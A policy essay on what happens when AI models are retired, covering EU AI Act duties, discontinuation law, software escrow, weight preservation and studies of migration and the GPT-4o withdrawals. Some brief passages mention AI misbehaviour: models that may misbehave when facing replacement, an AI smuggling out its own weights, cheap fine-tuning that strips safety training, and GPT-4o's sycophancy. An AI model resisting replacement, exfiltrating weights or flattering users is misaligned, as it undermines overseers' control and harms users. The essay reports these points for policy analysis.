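A hospital normally has only the lighter duties of a deployer. It takes on the provider's duties if it does one of three things:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system, though a contract may then allocate the duties differently;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- turns a system that wasn't high-risk into one that is, for example by using a general chatbot to sort emergency patients.

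If the triage company closes and the hospital's engineers replace the tool's model with another, that may well be a substantial modification. If so, the hospital would become the provider of a high-risk AI system, with duties it was probably never set up to meet. It would avoid those duties by leaving the old model in place.

When somebody else becomes the provider in this way, the original provider must give them adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow them access for testing. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary of this July's amendments, lists cooperation between companies in the supply chain among the main points of the final text. This duty to cooperate is the closest the AI Act comes to the IMDRF's handover.

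But the duty to cooperate begins when someone changes the system or its purpose, not when support ends. A hospital that keeps using an abandoned triage tool is not a new provider and can't demand the documents on this basis. The duty also doesn't apply if the original provider clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, which a chatbot company can do with a sentence in its terms. The company has another reason to exclude high-risk uses. Under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, a system marketed for general use without that exclusion counts as high-risk itself, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

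#### When the hospital only uses the system

As a deployer, the hospital must follow the instructions for use, have competent staff oversee the tool and monitor how it works. If the hospital has reason to think the tool endangers patients even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and stop using the tool. This duty would apply once nurses noticed that the tool underrated chest pain in women. Losing support would not automatically trigger the duty, so the Act is more lenient towards a hospital with an abandoned model than CISA is towards an agency with an abandoned router.

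The Act does provide for cases where the provider, here the triage company, no longer exists. After a serious incident, the hospital must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it must follow the provider's reporting rules, which normally allow up to 15 days, or 10 after a death. The hospital may still be unable to explain what went wrong.

The hospital must also keep the tool's automatic logs, if it controls them, for a period suited to the tool's purpose and at least six months. That minimum is too short for an injured patient, because EU product liability law gives the patient three years to sue after learning what happened. Other laws may require hospitals to keep medical records longer, but those records may not show which model produced a suggestion.

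#### Systems already in use

The postponed dates are December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as triage, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* discusses how the amendments clarify the exemption for systems already on the market. If one unit is on the market before the relevant date, later units of the same design are also exempt. Mayer Brown considers it unclear whether the postponement also covers public authorities, which could matter for public hospitals.

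The exemption was presumably meant to spare companies from redesigning products that already work, but it gives the triage company a reason to keep an abandoned model that it should replace. If its tool contains an open-weight model that nobody supports any longer, the company can keep selling the tool unchanged to new hospitals after 2027 without meeting the new requirements. Replacing the model with a safer one might make the tool subject to those requirements.

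### Small changes to an abandoned model

The one-third rule leaves a gap for models that people change only a little. Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model and then shuts down. A volunteer trains the model for a few hours on medical conversations, which happens to make it more willing to recommend drug doses, and posts the result online. Clinics in several countries download it as a general assistant for their staff. The volunteer used far less than a third of the computation used to train the original model, and so probably isn't a provider.

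Neither the Act nor the guidelines name anyone else. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) concludes that the original provider implicitly remains responsible, even for changes it didn't make. In this example, that provider no longer exists. Even a provider still in business would struggle to meet that responsibility, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the provider what they changed.

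Orrick sees one exception, where a modifier may become the provider by releasing the model under its own name or trademark. If regulators accepted this, the gap would shrink considerably, since people who post modified models usually rename them. But the European Commission says in its answers to common questions that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and it ties those circumstances to the one-third threshold, so a new name alone is probably not enough.

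It is also unclear how to count repeated changes. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total in case their own small modifications add up to a third. If ten different people each add 5%, the final model may differ greatly from the original without any of them reaching that threshold.

The Commission had a sensible reason to set a high threshold, since thousands of people adapt models for minor purposes and most of them couldn't cope with a provider's paperwork. Computation is also easier to measure than danger, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They also found that ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet its criterion today and says its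 approach may change.

The rules on high-risk systems will close much of the gap for the triage tool, because they make the company that sells the tool responsible for it no matter how little anyone changed the model. They don't apply to the clinics' general assistant unless someone presents it as suitable for a high-risk use or a clinic starts using it for one.

Developers can try to close the remaining gaps by contract. Orrick suggests requiring modifiers to report their changes, submit to audits and repay any fines they cause. This could work for a commercial model with known customers, but after a developer closes, nobody is left to receive the reports or carry out the audits. A developer that puts too many conditions in an open licence may also lose the exemptions for open-source models. It would be better to require anyone who publishes a modified model to state which model they started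 from, what they changed and whether they tested it afterwards. That would take the volunteer about an hour, and a clinic could then at least find out that nobody had checked the doses.

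## The view that a developer must arrange a continuation before it leaves

If a developer has closed, a clinic that finds a dangerous fault in its model has nobody to ask for a repair. Some people therefore think that developers should arrange for someone to take over a model's maintenance while they still have money, engineers and the weights.

Under a strict version of this view, the supplier of something essential may not stop providing it whenever it likes. Laws on telephone lines, medicines and medical devices already work this way to different degrees. Under a more permissive version, the supplier may stop but must hand over whatever others need to continue. Few laws require that, and some owners of retinal implants, robots and video games have been left without support when the supplier stopped.

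### Permission to stop a telephone service

Section 214 of the US Communications Act forbids a telephone company to discontinue, reduce or impair service to a community until the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) certifies that the public will not suffer. The company must notify its customers and the state before it applies. Before the FCC began loosening its rules in 2025, customers had 15 days to object, or 30 if the company was dominant in its market. If the FCC did nothing, the application was approved automatically on the 31st day after it was announced, or on the 60th if the company was dominant.

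If the FCC intervenes, it considers what continuing would cost the company, how much people need the service, and whether they can get an adequate alternative at a similar price. It can refuse permission to end the service or attach conditions. This means it can make a company continue a service that loses money, although it can't make a bankrupt company fund it.

After Hurricane Sandy wrecked the copper telephone lines on Fire Island, New York, Verizon applied in 2013 to replace them with a wireless service. It carried voice calls but didn't work with fax machines or many medical alarms. Residents protested, and Verizon withdrew the application and agreed to lay fibre. The application process gave residents time to show that the replacement was worse for some purposes, but 60 days' notice of a model's retirement may not give its users enough time to do the same.

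### Six months' warning for medicines and medical devices

The American rule on medicines is much weaker. Section 506C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers drugs that sustain life, treat debilitating conditions or have a role in emergency care or surgery. The manufacturer must notify the FDA and give its reasons at least six months before it permanently stops making such a drug, or before an interruption likely to disrupt supply. If it can't give six months' notice, it must report as soon as practicable, and no later than five business days after the interruption begins.

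The FDA can use those months to speed up its review of a competitor's drug or its inspection of another factory, but it can't order anyone to make the drug. If a manufacturer fails to report, the FDA sends it a letter and publishes both the letter and the reply, but the section provides no fine.

A similar rule for medical devices has applied in the European Union since 10 January 2025, under Article 10a of the Medical Device Regulation. A manufacturer must give six months' notice if it expects to interrupt or end the supply of a device and can reasonably foresee serious harm to patients or public health. In exceptional circumstances, it may give less notice. It must inform its national authority and the hospitals, doctors and dealers it supplies directly, and explain why. The dealers must then pass the warning on without undue delay, so that it also reaches hospitals the manufacturer doesn't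 supply directly. The article doesn't let the authority make the manufacturer continue supplying the device.

### A discontinuation rule for AI models

If a rule like section 214 covered AI, the developer of the triage model would have to apply for permission before retiring it. Hospitals could object, and a regulator would ask whether the proposed replacement was adequate for triage, not just better on average.

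But an AI developer often doesn't know who uses its model, whereas a telephone company knows whose lines it is disconnecting, so the hospitals would have to hear about the application and come forward. The developer would also have to keep computers reserved for the old model while the regulator decided. It could avoid the procedure by forbidding medical use in its terms, and hospitals might then have fewer models to choose from. If the developer had run out of money, the regulator's refusal would achieve little.

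A duty to give notice would be easier to copy, and Article 10a may already apply to part of the chain. If the triage tool is a medical device and its maker expects to withdraw it, the maker may owe hospitals six months' warning. It can't give that warning if the model's developer has given it only 60 days' notice. The maker might plead exceptional circumstances, but short notice is ordinary practice among AI developers, and a successful plea wouldn't help the hospitals. The article puts no duty on a company that supplies only a component, so it doesn't require the model's developer to give earlier notice.

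### Second Sight's retinal implants

Second Sight, a Californian company, made the Argus II, an implant that gives some blind people limited artificial vision. A camera in a pair of glasses sends images to a processor worn on the body, which turns them into signals for electrodes on the retina. More than 350 people received one of the company's retinal implants.

Second Sight stopped making the implants in 2019 to concentrate on a device for the brain, and laid off most of its staff in 2020 when it nearly ran out of money. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris described the consequences in IEEE Spectrum in 2022. Jeroen Perk, a Dutch user, broke his processing unit and couldn't get a replacement from the company, so he found spare parts through his own contacts. Ross Doerr's doctors wanted an MRI scan to check for a brain tumour, but they couldn't reach anyone at Second Sight to ask how to do it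 safely with the implant. The company survived and merged with a maker of drug implants in 2022.

Perk needed hardware that nobody else made, and a copy of the software wouldn't have replaced it. Doerr's doctors needed information, which the company could have left with a hospital or a regulator at almost no cost. A developer that can't afford to keep a model running can still leave its documentation with someone users can reach.

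The company still existed when users lost its help. A duty that began only at bankruptcy would not have applied when the company dropped the product and laid off staff. AI developers also retire most models while still in business, so a useful rule would have to take effect when support ends.

### The Moxie robot

Moxie was an $800 robot companion for children, made by the Californian company Embodied. It talked with a child by sending the child's speech to AI models on remote servers. In December 2024, Embodied told owners that an investment had fallen through, that it would soon close, and that the robot would stop working when its servers shut down. Some parents had to explain to their children that the robot, which the children saw as a friend, was going away.

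Embodied then did more than it had to by releasing an update that let the robot connect to a server on the owner's computer and supporting OpenMoxie, a free program that runs that server. Owners had to install the update while the company's servers still worked. Those who heard about it too late or couldn't set up a home server risked having a robot that no longer spoke.

OpenMoxie also depended on a hosted model, and owners needed their own OpenAI account to use it. Embodied could hand over only the connection to the model, because it had never possessed the model itself. The robot's conversations therefore depended on OpenAI, which could retire a model too. The triage company would be in the same position if it released its source code before closing.

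### The campaign to keep video games playable

Video-game players have tried to make this kind of handover a legal duty. In April 2024, Ubisoft, a French publisher, ended access to its racing game *The Crew* for everyone who had bought it. A campaign then asked the European Union to require publishers to leave games playable when they withdraw support. The European Union's *14th valid initiative ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’ submitted to the Commission for examination* (2026) records that the campaign collected 1,294,188 verified signatures and reached the minimum number in 24 countries.

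The request was narrower than critics sometimes suggested. A publisher could comply, for example, by releasing a version of the game that works offline or by letting players run their own servers. The organisers didn't ask publishers to keep paying for servers or to give up their intellectual property, and they told the EU institutions that they meant only future games.

The Commission declined on 16 June 2026. In its communication *on the European Citizens’ Initiative (ECI) ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’* (2026), it concluded that a legal duty to keep games playable "would not be proportionate". It gave several reasons:

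- copyright lets owners decide how long others may use their work;
- a handover could expose trade secrets, or break licences for music, brands and software that belong to other companies;
- publishers would have to pay for engineering and testing at a time when many studios were laying off staff;
- players on unsupported servers could face security risks, which might also damage the publisher's reputation.

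Consumer organisations had given the European Commission a good answer for single-player games that contact the publisher only to check that the player has paid. The publisher could remove the check and owe nothing more. That argument would also cover a dictation program that contains its own model but won't start without a login. It doesn't help users of a hosted model, because nearly all the computation happens on the developer's computers and the only thing worth handing over is the model itself. A model's weights are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, so the Commission's objections apply to them at least as strongly as to a game's server code.

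The Commission's conclusion about proportionality does not necessarily apply to a hospital. The Commission was weighing publishers' rights and costs against the loss of a game. A court or legislature assessing a triage model would also have to consider injured patients.

#### Refunds for services that end early

The Commission also argued that consumers already have some protection. Under the EU's Digital Content Directive, ending a digital service sooner than a consumer could reasonably expect can breach the contract. In the Commission's example, a consumer who pays in advance for five years can reclaim the price of the fifth if the company ends the service after four. If the contract has no fixed length, the refund depends on how long such services normally last and how the company advertised this one. Players can also reclaim game currency they bought and never spent.

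A refund would be worth little to most users of an AI model. Someone who pays by the month has little to reclaim, and the company may well be continuing the service with a different model. The Directive protects only consumers, so the triage company and the hospital can't rely on it. Consumer groups told the Commission that players mostly want to keep their games rather than get their money back.

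#### What has happened since June

The European Commission still intends to act without a new law. According to its *Commission will engage with industry following European Citizens' Initiative* (2026), it will bring publishers and consumer representatives together by the end of 2026 to work towards a voluntary code on ending games. It has also promised a report on the Digital Content Directive by then, and the report will cover discontinued services.

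Dawn's *EU admits it can't save discontinued video games* reports that the organisers told AFP they want the European Parliament to go further and add a ban on disabling purchased games to the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law. The Commission presented its proposal for the law in November, according to Steininger's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* reported on 11 November 2026 that the industry's immediate complaints were about other matters, such as limits on loot boxes (paid prizes with random contents) and virtual currencies.

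American legislators have been more willing to propose a duty. California's AB 1921 would require publishers to provide ordinary use of a game for three years after its last sale. After that, they would have to offer a way to keep playing, such as an offline mode, unless security or the law made this impossible. A state Senate committee approved the bill on 29 June 2026 (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026, *Stop Killing Videogames*). In October, Representative Ritchie Torres announced a federal bill on game ownership that would cover decommissioned online games (Wilde, 2026, *US lawmaker calls videogame purchases rentals disguised as sales*).

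California's combination of a minimum period and a handover is a better pattern for AI than either part alone. Three more years would give a hospital time to replace a triage model, and the handover would protect hospitals that couldn't replace theirs in time. But the security exception would probably excuse developers of the most capable models from handing over anything.

### How software escrow works, and when it fails

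Businesses have long used escrow to arrange a handover. The maker of a program deposits its source code and build instructions with an escrow agent, a company that both the maker and the customer trust. A contract between the three lists the events that allow the agent to release the deposit, typically the maker's insolvency or its failure to maintain the program. If the customer tells the agent that one of these events has happened, the maker usually has a short time to object. If it doesn't object, the agent releases the code, which the customer may use to maintain its own copy but not to sell the program to others.

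Software escrow works best for a slow failure of a fairly simple program. A common problem is that the maker stops updating the deposit, so the customer receives the code for a version it no longer uses. The deposit may also be missing a component, which an agent won't notice if it checks only whether the files open, so a careful customer pays for a trial build. The maker can dispute the release, and the dispute may take months. Even with a perfect deposit, the customer doesn't get the help of the engineers who understood the code.

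Insolvency law can also interfere. If a bankrupt company abandons a licensing contract, section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code lets the customer keep its rights to use the licensed intellectual property, along with its rights under a related escrow agreement. The customer can't require the company to keep repairing the program. Other countries may give customers less protection.

Customers with their own copy of a program can keep running it while they argue with the escrow agent, but a hosted service may shut down as soon as its maker stops paying the cloud company. Some escrow agreements therefore include the passwords and permissions someone else would need to take over the running system. A hosted AI model would need an even larger deposit.

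| What to deposit | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The weights of the exact version in use | A neighbouring version may rank patients differently |
| The software and settings that run the model | The weights are just a very large file of numbers |
| The hidden instructions and filters around the model | The same weights may give less safe answers |
| Test cases with the original model's answers | Nobody can tell whether the restored model behaves as before |
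| Written permission to run and change the model | The custodian may have a model that it can't legally use |
| A contract for suitable computers | The model may be too large for any machine the hospital owns |

The triage company can deposit its own instructions and tests, but only the developer can deposit the weights. The developer has little reason to do so for a customer that pays $50,000 a year. A large health service buying for many hospitals might be able to insist on a deposit.

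### Anthropic's promise to keep its weights

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a small, low-cost step that would let it make old models available again. When it deprecates a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use, and stores the answers with a report. It doesn't promise to act on any preferences the model expresses.

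Anthropic's stated reasons are the four downsides of retirement already mentioned, for users, research, safety and possibly the models themselves. On safety, it hopes that preserving models will make them less likely to misbehave when they face replacement.

In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom rejects the argument about bad behaviour. He thinks a company that has to choose a policy to avoid provoking its AI should never have deployed that AI. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who dismissed two of Anthropic's four reasons as science fiction but was entirely in favour of archiving weights. One can therefore support the promise without settling whether models have interests. Anthropic's reasons don't include keeping a safety-relevant product running or helping an injured person prove a claim, and the company designed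 its promise accordingly.

#### Claude Opus 3 after retirement

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service and, on request, to API users. It said it would grant these requests liberally. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic chose to keep this model available because researchers found it interesting and many users loved its character.

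The company also set up a newsletter for essays by Opus 3, after the model's interview answers expressed an interest in sharing its reflections. Anthropic planned weekly essays for at least three months. Its staff review the essays before posting them but don't edit them.

Anthropic's handling of Opus 3 shows that a developer can formally retire a model and still provide it to the people who care most about it. But Anthropic made no similar commitment for other models, because of the cost. Popularity and research interest are also poor guides to which models hospitals or factories depend on, since an unremarkable model might be used in a hundred medical products without attracting a campaign to keep it available.

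#### Preservation and access

For other retired models, Anthropic has promised only to keep the file. A hospital can't send a patient's case to a stored file, and no customer has a right to make Anthropic run the model again. According to Mowshowitz, running an old model means that engineers must keep it compatible with systems that change around it, and the company must either reserve computers for it or start them up whenever a request arrives. He suggests offering old models at a higher price and with slower or less reliable service, which a historian of AI could probably accept but a triage nurse could not.

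The promise also lasts only as long as Anthropic does. Mowshowitz proposes that the company commit to having others take over the weights if it closes and keep them until they are safe to release. Leaving this out is a strange gap in a promise about preservation, because customers would most need somebody else to hold a copy if the company closed.

Outsiders can't easily check whether a company still has a private model file. *Proof of retention*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests a cryptographic method. When the company archives a model, it registers a fingerprint of the file, a short code calculated from its contents. It then regularly publishes a mathematical proof that it still has the matching file, without revealing the contents. An auditor would have to confirm at the start that the file contained the model, since a company could otherwise register a file full of zeros. The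 proposal describes this as safer than escrow because nobody makes another copy. This does reduce the risk of theft, but if the company collapses, its only copy could be lost, and earlier proofs wouldn't help recover it.

### Retired models as evidence

*The Retiring Witness* (Siddiqui, 2026) gives another reason for escrow, which is that people could use retired models to investigate past decisions. EU law makes providers of high-risk systems keep technical documents for ten years and some automatic logs for at least six months. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) points out that neither rule requires anyone to keep the model in working order. In Siddiqui's sample of 22 retirements by three companies, the median time from release to retirement was 16.4 months. That is longer than the 6 to 12 months in the trackers that Kim cites, but far shorter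 than the ten years for which providers must keep technical documents.

Suppose a woman with a heart attack waited two hours because the triage tool ranked her low. The records may show what the nurse typed and how the tool ranked her, but not whether it would have ranked a man with the same symptoms higher, unless somebody tested that at the time. To find out later, an investigator has to run both versions of the case through the same model.

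The recommended replacement for a retired model isn't a reliable substitute. Siddiqui gave several models the same 50 cases, each of which the model had to approve or decline. Ku then compared the retired Llama 3.3 70B with GPT-OSS 120B, the replacement recommended by the cloud host Groq. They disagreed on 19 cases, or 38%, and in 18 of those the newer model declined what the older one had approved. Repeating a case with the same model changed its decision only about 2% of the time. The two models ran with different settings, and Ku made the comparison after the experiment, so 38% isn't a general estimate. Still, an investigator can't assume that the new model would have decided as the old one did.

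Even with the right model, a single rerun proves little, because the same model can answer differently on another occasion. If an investigator runs a case *n* times and gets the same ranking every time, the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval for the rate of different rankings is roughly:

3.84 ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

If thirty runs all give the same answer, the true rate of different answers could still be as high as 11%, and it takes 157 identical answers to bring that limit below 2.4%. This assumes the runs are independent, which may not hold on shared computers. Ku and Siddiqui therefore want investigators to fix the number of runs, the change they will test and the method of analysis before they see any results. They also want the company using the model to record its exact version, settings, instructions and host at the time of the decision, and whether anyone holds the model in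 escrow.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) warns that a provider may update or retire a model between an incident and the investigation, and calls for a way to certify which version an investigator is examining. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of bias audits, tested four hosted models. The providers, none of which had a duty to tell the auditors, later retired two of the models, scheduled a third for shutdown and removed the fourth from the service the researchers had used.

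Evidentiary escrow would fill the gap in EU product liability law described earlier, where a developer that has deleted the weights may have nothing to disclose. It is also less demanding than keeping a service running, because the custodian would load the model only a few times a year, on a court's or regulator's order, and could take a week over each case. But escrow would only help to explain an injury and perhaps to compensate for it, so the hospital would still need another way to sort its patients.

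### Dangerous weights and restricted custody

The obvious way to guarantee a continuation is to publish the weights when the developer leaves. Every hospital could keep a copy, so the model's survival wouldn't depend on a single custodian that might lose it or go bankrupt. But nobody could take the model back if it proved useful for designing weapons or breaking into computers. People could also remove its safety training, which researchers have done to other models for very little money.

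This objection weakens as a model ages. The EU's Code of Practice stops requiring developers to protect a model's weights once anyone can download a more capable model, and a custodian could be allowed to publish a retired model under a similar condition. Developers would still object that the weights reveal trade secrets. That is a reason to pay them or delay publication, but it is a commercial concern rather than a safety one.

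Until then, a developer could give the weights to a single custodian that lets approved people use the model without copying it. The hospital would send cases and receive answers, much as it does now. This answers most of the objection to publishing the weights. But a second copy is another target for thieves, and a small escrow company might protect it less well than the developer did. The custodian would need security comparable to the developer's and would have to refuse dangerous requests.

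Haggstrom goes further and argues that some weights are too dangerous for anyone to keep. If a company discovers after release that its model is extremely good at making biological weapons, he thinks the company may have to break a promise to preserve the model, because somebody could steal the weights or an AI could smuggle them out. A reader commented on his article that researchers could study the model in a high-security facility with no internet connection, perhaps with a set date for permanent deletion.

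The reader's suggestion works well for preserving evidence, because a deletion date soon after the EU's ten-year limit on most product liability claims would keep the model available for most patients who might sue. It wouldn't help a hospital that needs the model to sort patients within seconds, because the hospital couldn't reach it from outside. If a model is both dangerous and essential, its custodian would have to run a secure online service with staff on duty day and night, which would nearly make the custodian an AI company.

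## What happens when a model is switched off

Few customers would need escrow or a custodian if they could all move to another model before the old one was switched off. The contract view assumes that most of them can, as long as the developer gives notice. In September 2026, Kim tested this assumption by checking when programmers replaced the models they used.

### How many projects moved in time

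Kim searched GitHub, a website where programmers store and publish code. Each change to a project there has a date and a description. Kim looked for descriptions that named a retired model and contained a word such as "deprecated" or "migrate", and collected 22,555 changes from 17,703 projects.

Kim then compared these changes with 46 retirement entries compiled from the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A change counted as a match if its description named the retired model and used a verb such as "replace" or "remove". Kim excluded changes that moved a project *to* that model from an older one. That left 5,139 changes, of which 3,933 involved models that the developers had already shut down.

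Keywords are a crude way to sort code changes, so two graduate researchers independently read 300 of them. They agreed that only 62% were real moves away from a retired model. Many of the others updated only a list of models or some documentation. These false matches were more common before the shutdown date than after it, which made programmers seem to switch earlier than they did. In the raw data, 72% of the changes came after shutdown. After correcting for the false matches, Kim estimates 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

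The median change came 39 days after shutdown. Of the late changes, 27% came within a month and 55% within three months. Well-known projects were no quicker than obscure ones. Projects that had already been through one retirement were late just as often the next time, but they caught up sooner.

Only some of the 82% of moves that came after a shutdown were repairs to broken products. Among the late changes that the two researchers confirmed as real, 40% repaired a product that had been working, 45% were planned changes whose descriptions mentioned no fault, and 14% tidied up lists of models. Multiplying 82% by 40% suggests that about a third of all moves were repairs after a shutdown.

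Some of the other late changes were probably harmless, since a programmer might have stopped using the model in time and deleted its name from the code months later. But Kim's method also misses projects whose programmers never replaced the model, and some of those may have permanently stopped working.

### Silent failure

Some products also break without anyone noticing. When a program sends a request to a retired model, it normally gets an error. Programmers often write code that catches errors so that one failed request doesn't crash the product, and the user sees something else, such as an apology, an empty result or a default answer. If the code doesn't also alert the programmer, the product seems to work even though the model is gone.

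One program in Kim's sample identified dog breeds. After its model was retired, the program answered "Golden Retriever" for every dog. In another project, the AI analysis failed after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, and nobody noticed for weeks.

The two researchers found silent failures in 14 of 180 confirmed moves, or 8%. The true share may be higher, because programmers can describe only the silent failures they notice. Some of the "planned" changes may therefore have repaired products that had been giving useless answers for weeks.

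The owner of a poodle will spot the mistake immediately. If a triage tool had the same flaw and ranked every patient "standard", a nurse might take much longer to notice, because that rank is believable for most patients, so the hospital would be safer if the tool stopped working entirely.

### Whether longer notice helps

Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice of the retirements in the study, and 89% of the moves away from its models were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, and only about one in seven moves away from it were late. Kim concludes that the length of notice is the policy most clearly associated with whether customers' products break.

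In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice multiplies the odds of a late change by about 0.39 (2⁻¹·³⁶). If nine changes were late for every one on time, doubling the notice would cut the late share from 90% to about 78%, a real improvement that would still leave most customers late.

The individual retirements fit this pattern less neatly:

| What the developer retired | Days of notice | Changes made after shutdown |
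|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Users of the GPT-4 vision preview had six months' notice and did no better than users of Claude models who had two months. The Assistants API, whose users had a year, is also hard to compare with the other cases. Customers can often replace a model by changing its name in their code, but they had to rewrite their programs to leave the Assistants API. People facing a large job may start earlier, however much notice they get.

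Kim's estimate is also less precise than it looks. The statistical model uses thousands of code changes, but the notice period varied only between retirements, and there were just 13 of them. Across those 13, the link between longer notice and fewer late changes falls slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Longer notice probably helps, but this study can't establish how much a hospital would gain from a year's notice instead of 60 days.

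How firm a shutdown date is may matter as well as how far off it is. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, it gave an "earliest" shutdown date, and it later postponed the shutdown from 31 March to 1 June 2026. Programmers moved off the model at a steady 23 to 29 changes a week from February to July, with no rush before either date. By contrast, in the first week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, fixes ran at 25 times their earlier rate.

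Developers seem to lose few customers by giving short notice. After OpenAI announced a long list of shutdowns for 2026, one programmer replied in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's forum, that the list would push them towards Mistral, Chinese or open models. But in Kim's data, only 8% of the projects that named a replacement switched to another company, and those whose products had broken were no more likely to switch. This counts against the contract view, which relies on customers to punish developers that treat them poorly.

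A cheaper remedy is to send the warning to the software as well as its owner. Kim suggests putting it in the model's replies, where the program would receive it. OpenAI already lets programs look up a model's shutdown date. A triage company could use this to alert its engineers months ahead, but the hospital would still depend on the company to pass the warning on.

### Whether hospitals would do better

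Kim's study covers open-source programs, many of which may be hobby projects. A company that sells triage software has paying customers and probably employs someone to read the developer's emails, so it should be late less often.

In the study, programs that only sent text to a model needed a median of six new lines of code, while those built on fine-tuned models needed nearly 700. The larger programs were late about as often as the small ones, so programmers don't seem to start much earlier when they have more at stake.

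Few of them seem to have checked the new model's answers, either, since only 4.5% of the descriptions mentioned an evaluation or a set of tests. After changing the model's name, the triage company must also revalidate its tool, which would be harder than making the change on time.

### The withdrawals of GPT-4o

Private users have no code to change, but some depended on a particular model for company or help with their work. The best-studied case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in stages. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives most of the early dates, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* covers its withdrawal from the last ChatGPT users.

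| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI released GPT-4o |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on launching GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again |
| 17 February 2026 | OpenAI removed the ChatGPT version of the model from the API |
| 3 April 2026 | Access ended for businesses and universities that had built custom assistants on it in ChatGPT |
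| 23 October 2026 | Shutdown date that OpenAI set for the original version in the API |
| 14 January 2027 | Shutdown date for the last two versions in the API |

The version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT users had known in its last months was gone by 17 February, although OpenAI still sold a model called GPT-4o through its API. Wu points out that OpenAI had not released a fixed copy of that later version. The newest fixed copy dated from November 2024.

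OpenAI justified the February removal by saying that its newer models had more of the warmth users wanted, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. The percentage may understate demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. If the total included free users, most of the users counted couldn't have chosen GPT-4o.

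After the first removal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised ample notice of any future one, according to Nairametrics (2026). OpenAI then gave fifteen days' notice of the next. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called this a breach of trust, which was a fair criticism of the length of notice.

### What users missed

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the first protest through 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written on the social network X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and classified every post. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

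People who believe this can't simply move their companion to another company's model, which may be why few of the posts discussed leaving. A programmer who loses a model can test whether the replacement does the same job, but for Rui's friend, no replacement could pass that test.

Lai also found that users objected to having no choice. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. The share was 52% among posts with words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of those posts. This is fairly weak evidence that the lack of choice caused the protest, since someone who complains of being forced is already close to complaining about rights.

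Wu's study covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, by which time the second removal had taken effect. It includes 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Wu used an AI model to sort the posts into categories and found 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% cited the way the model replied, and 28% cited the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count toward two reasons.

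The users' demands were broader than the hashtag suggests. Users made specific demands in 27,560 posts. In 46% of these, they wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted access to the model. They asked for a fairer transition, for example with more notice, in 12%, and for compensation or a similar remedy in only 1%, so a right to a refund would not meet most of their demands.

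Both studies describe people who cared enough to post under a campaign's hashtag, often repeatedly. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, so neither sample can be used to estimate how many users were attached to GPT-4o or how badly its removal affected them. Wu's categories also need more checking. So far, one person has reclassified a sample of 200 posts, covering only the categories for reasons, and the agreement with the original classification was moderate to good.

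Wu did the sorting with GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI will shut down on the same day as the last versions of GPT-4o. Anyone who wants to repeat the analysis with the same model has until 14 January.

### Withdrawal as a safety measure

Some critics think OpenAI should have withdrawn GPT-4o sooner. In April 2025, the company reversed an update that had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Later that year, several families sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to their relatives' suicides. Wu records that in November an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

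VentureBeat reports one critic's argument that the campaign to keep GPT-4o was evidence of the problem, because the model had pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement. This may be true of some users, but people also campaign to save libraries and bus routes. By that reasoning, any popular model would be dangerous, and any user who objected would seem to prove the critic right.

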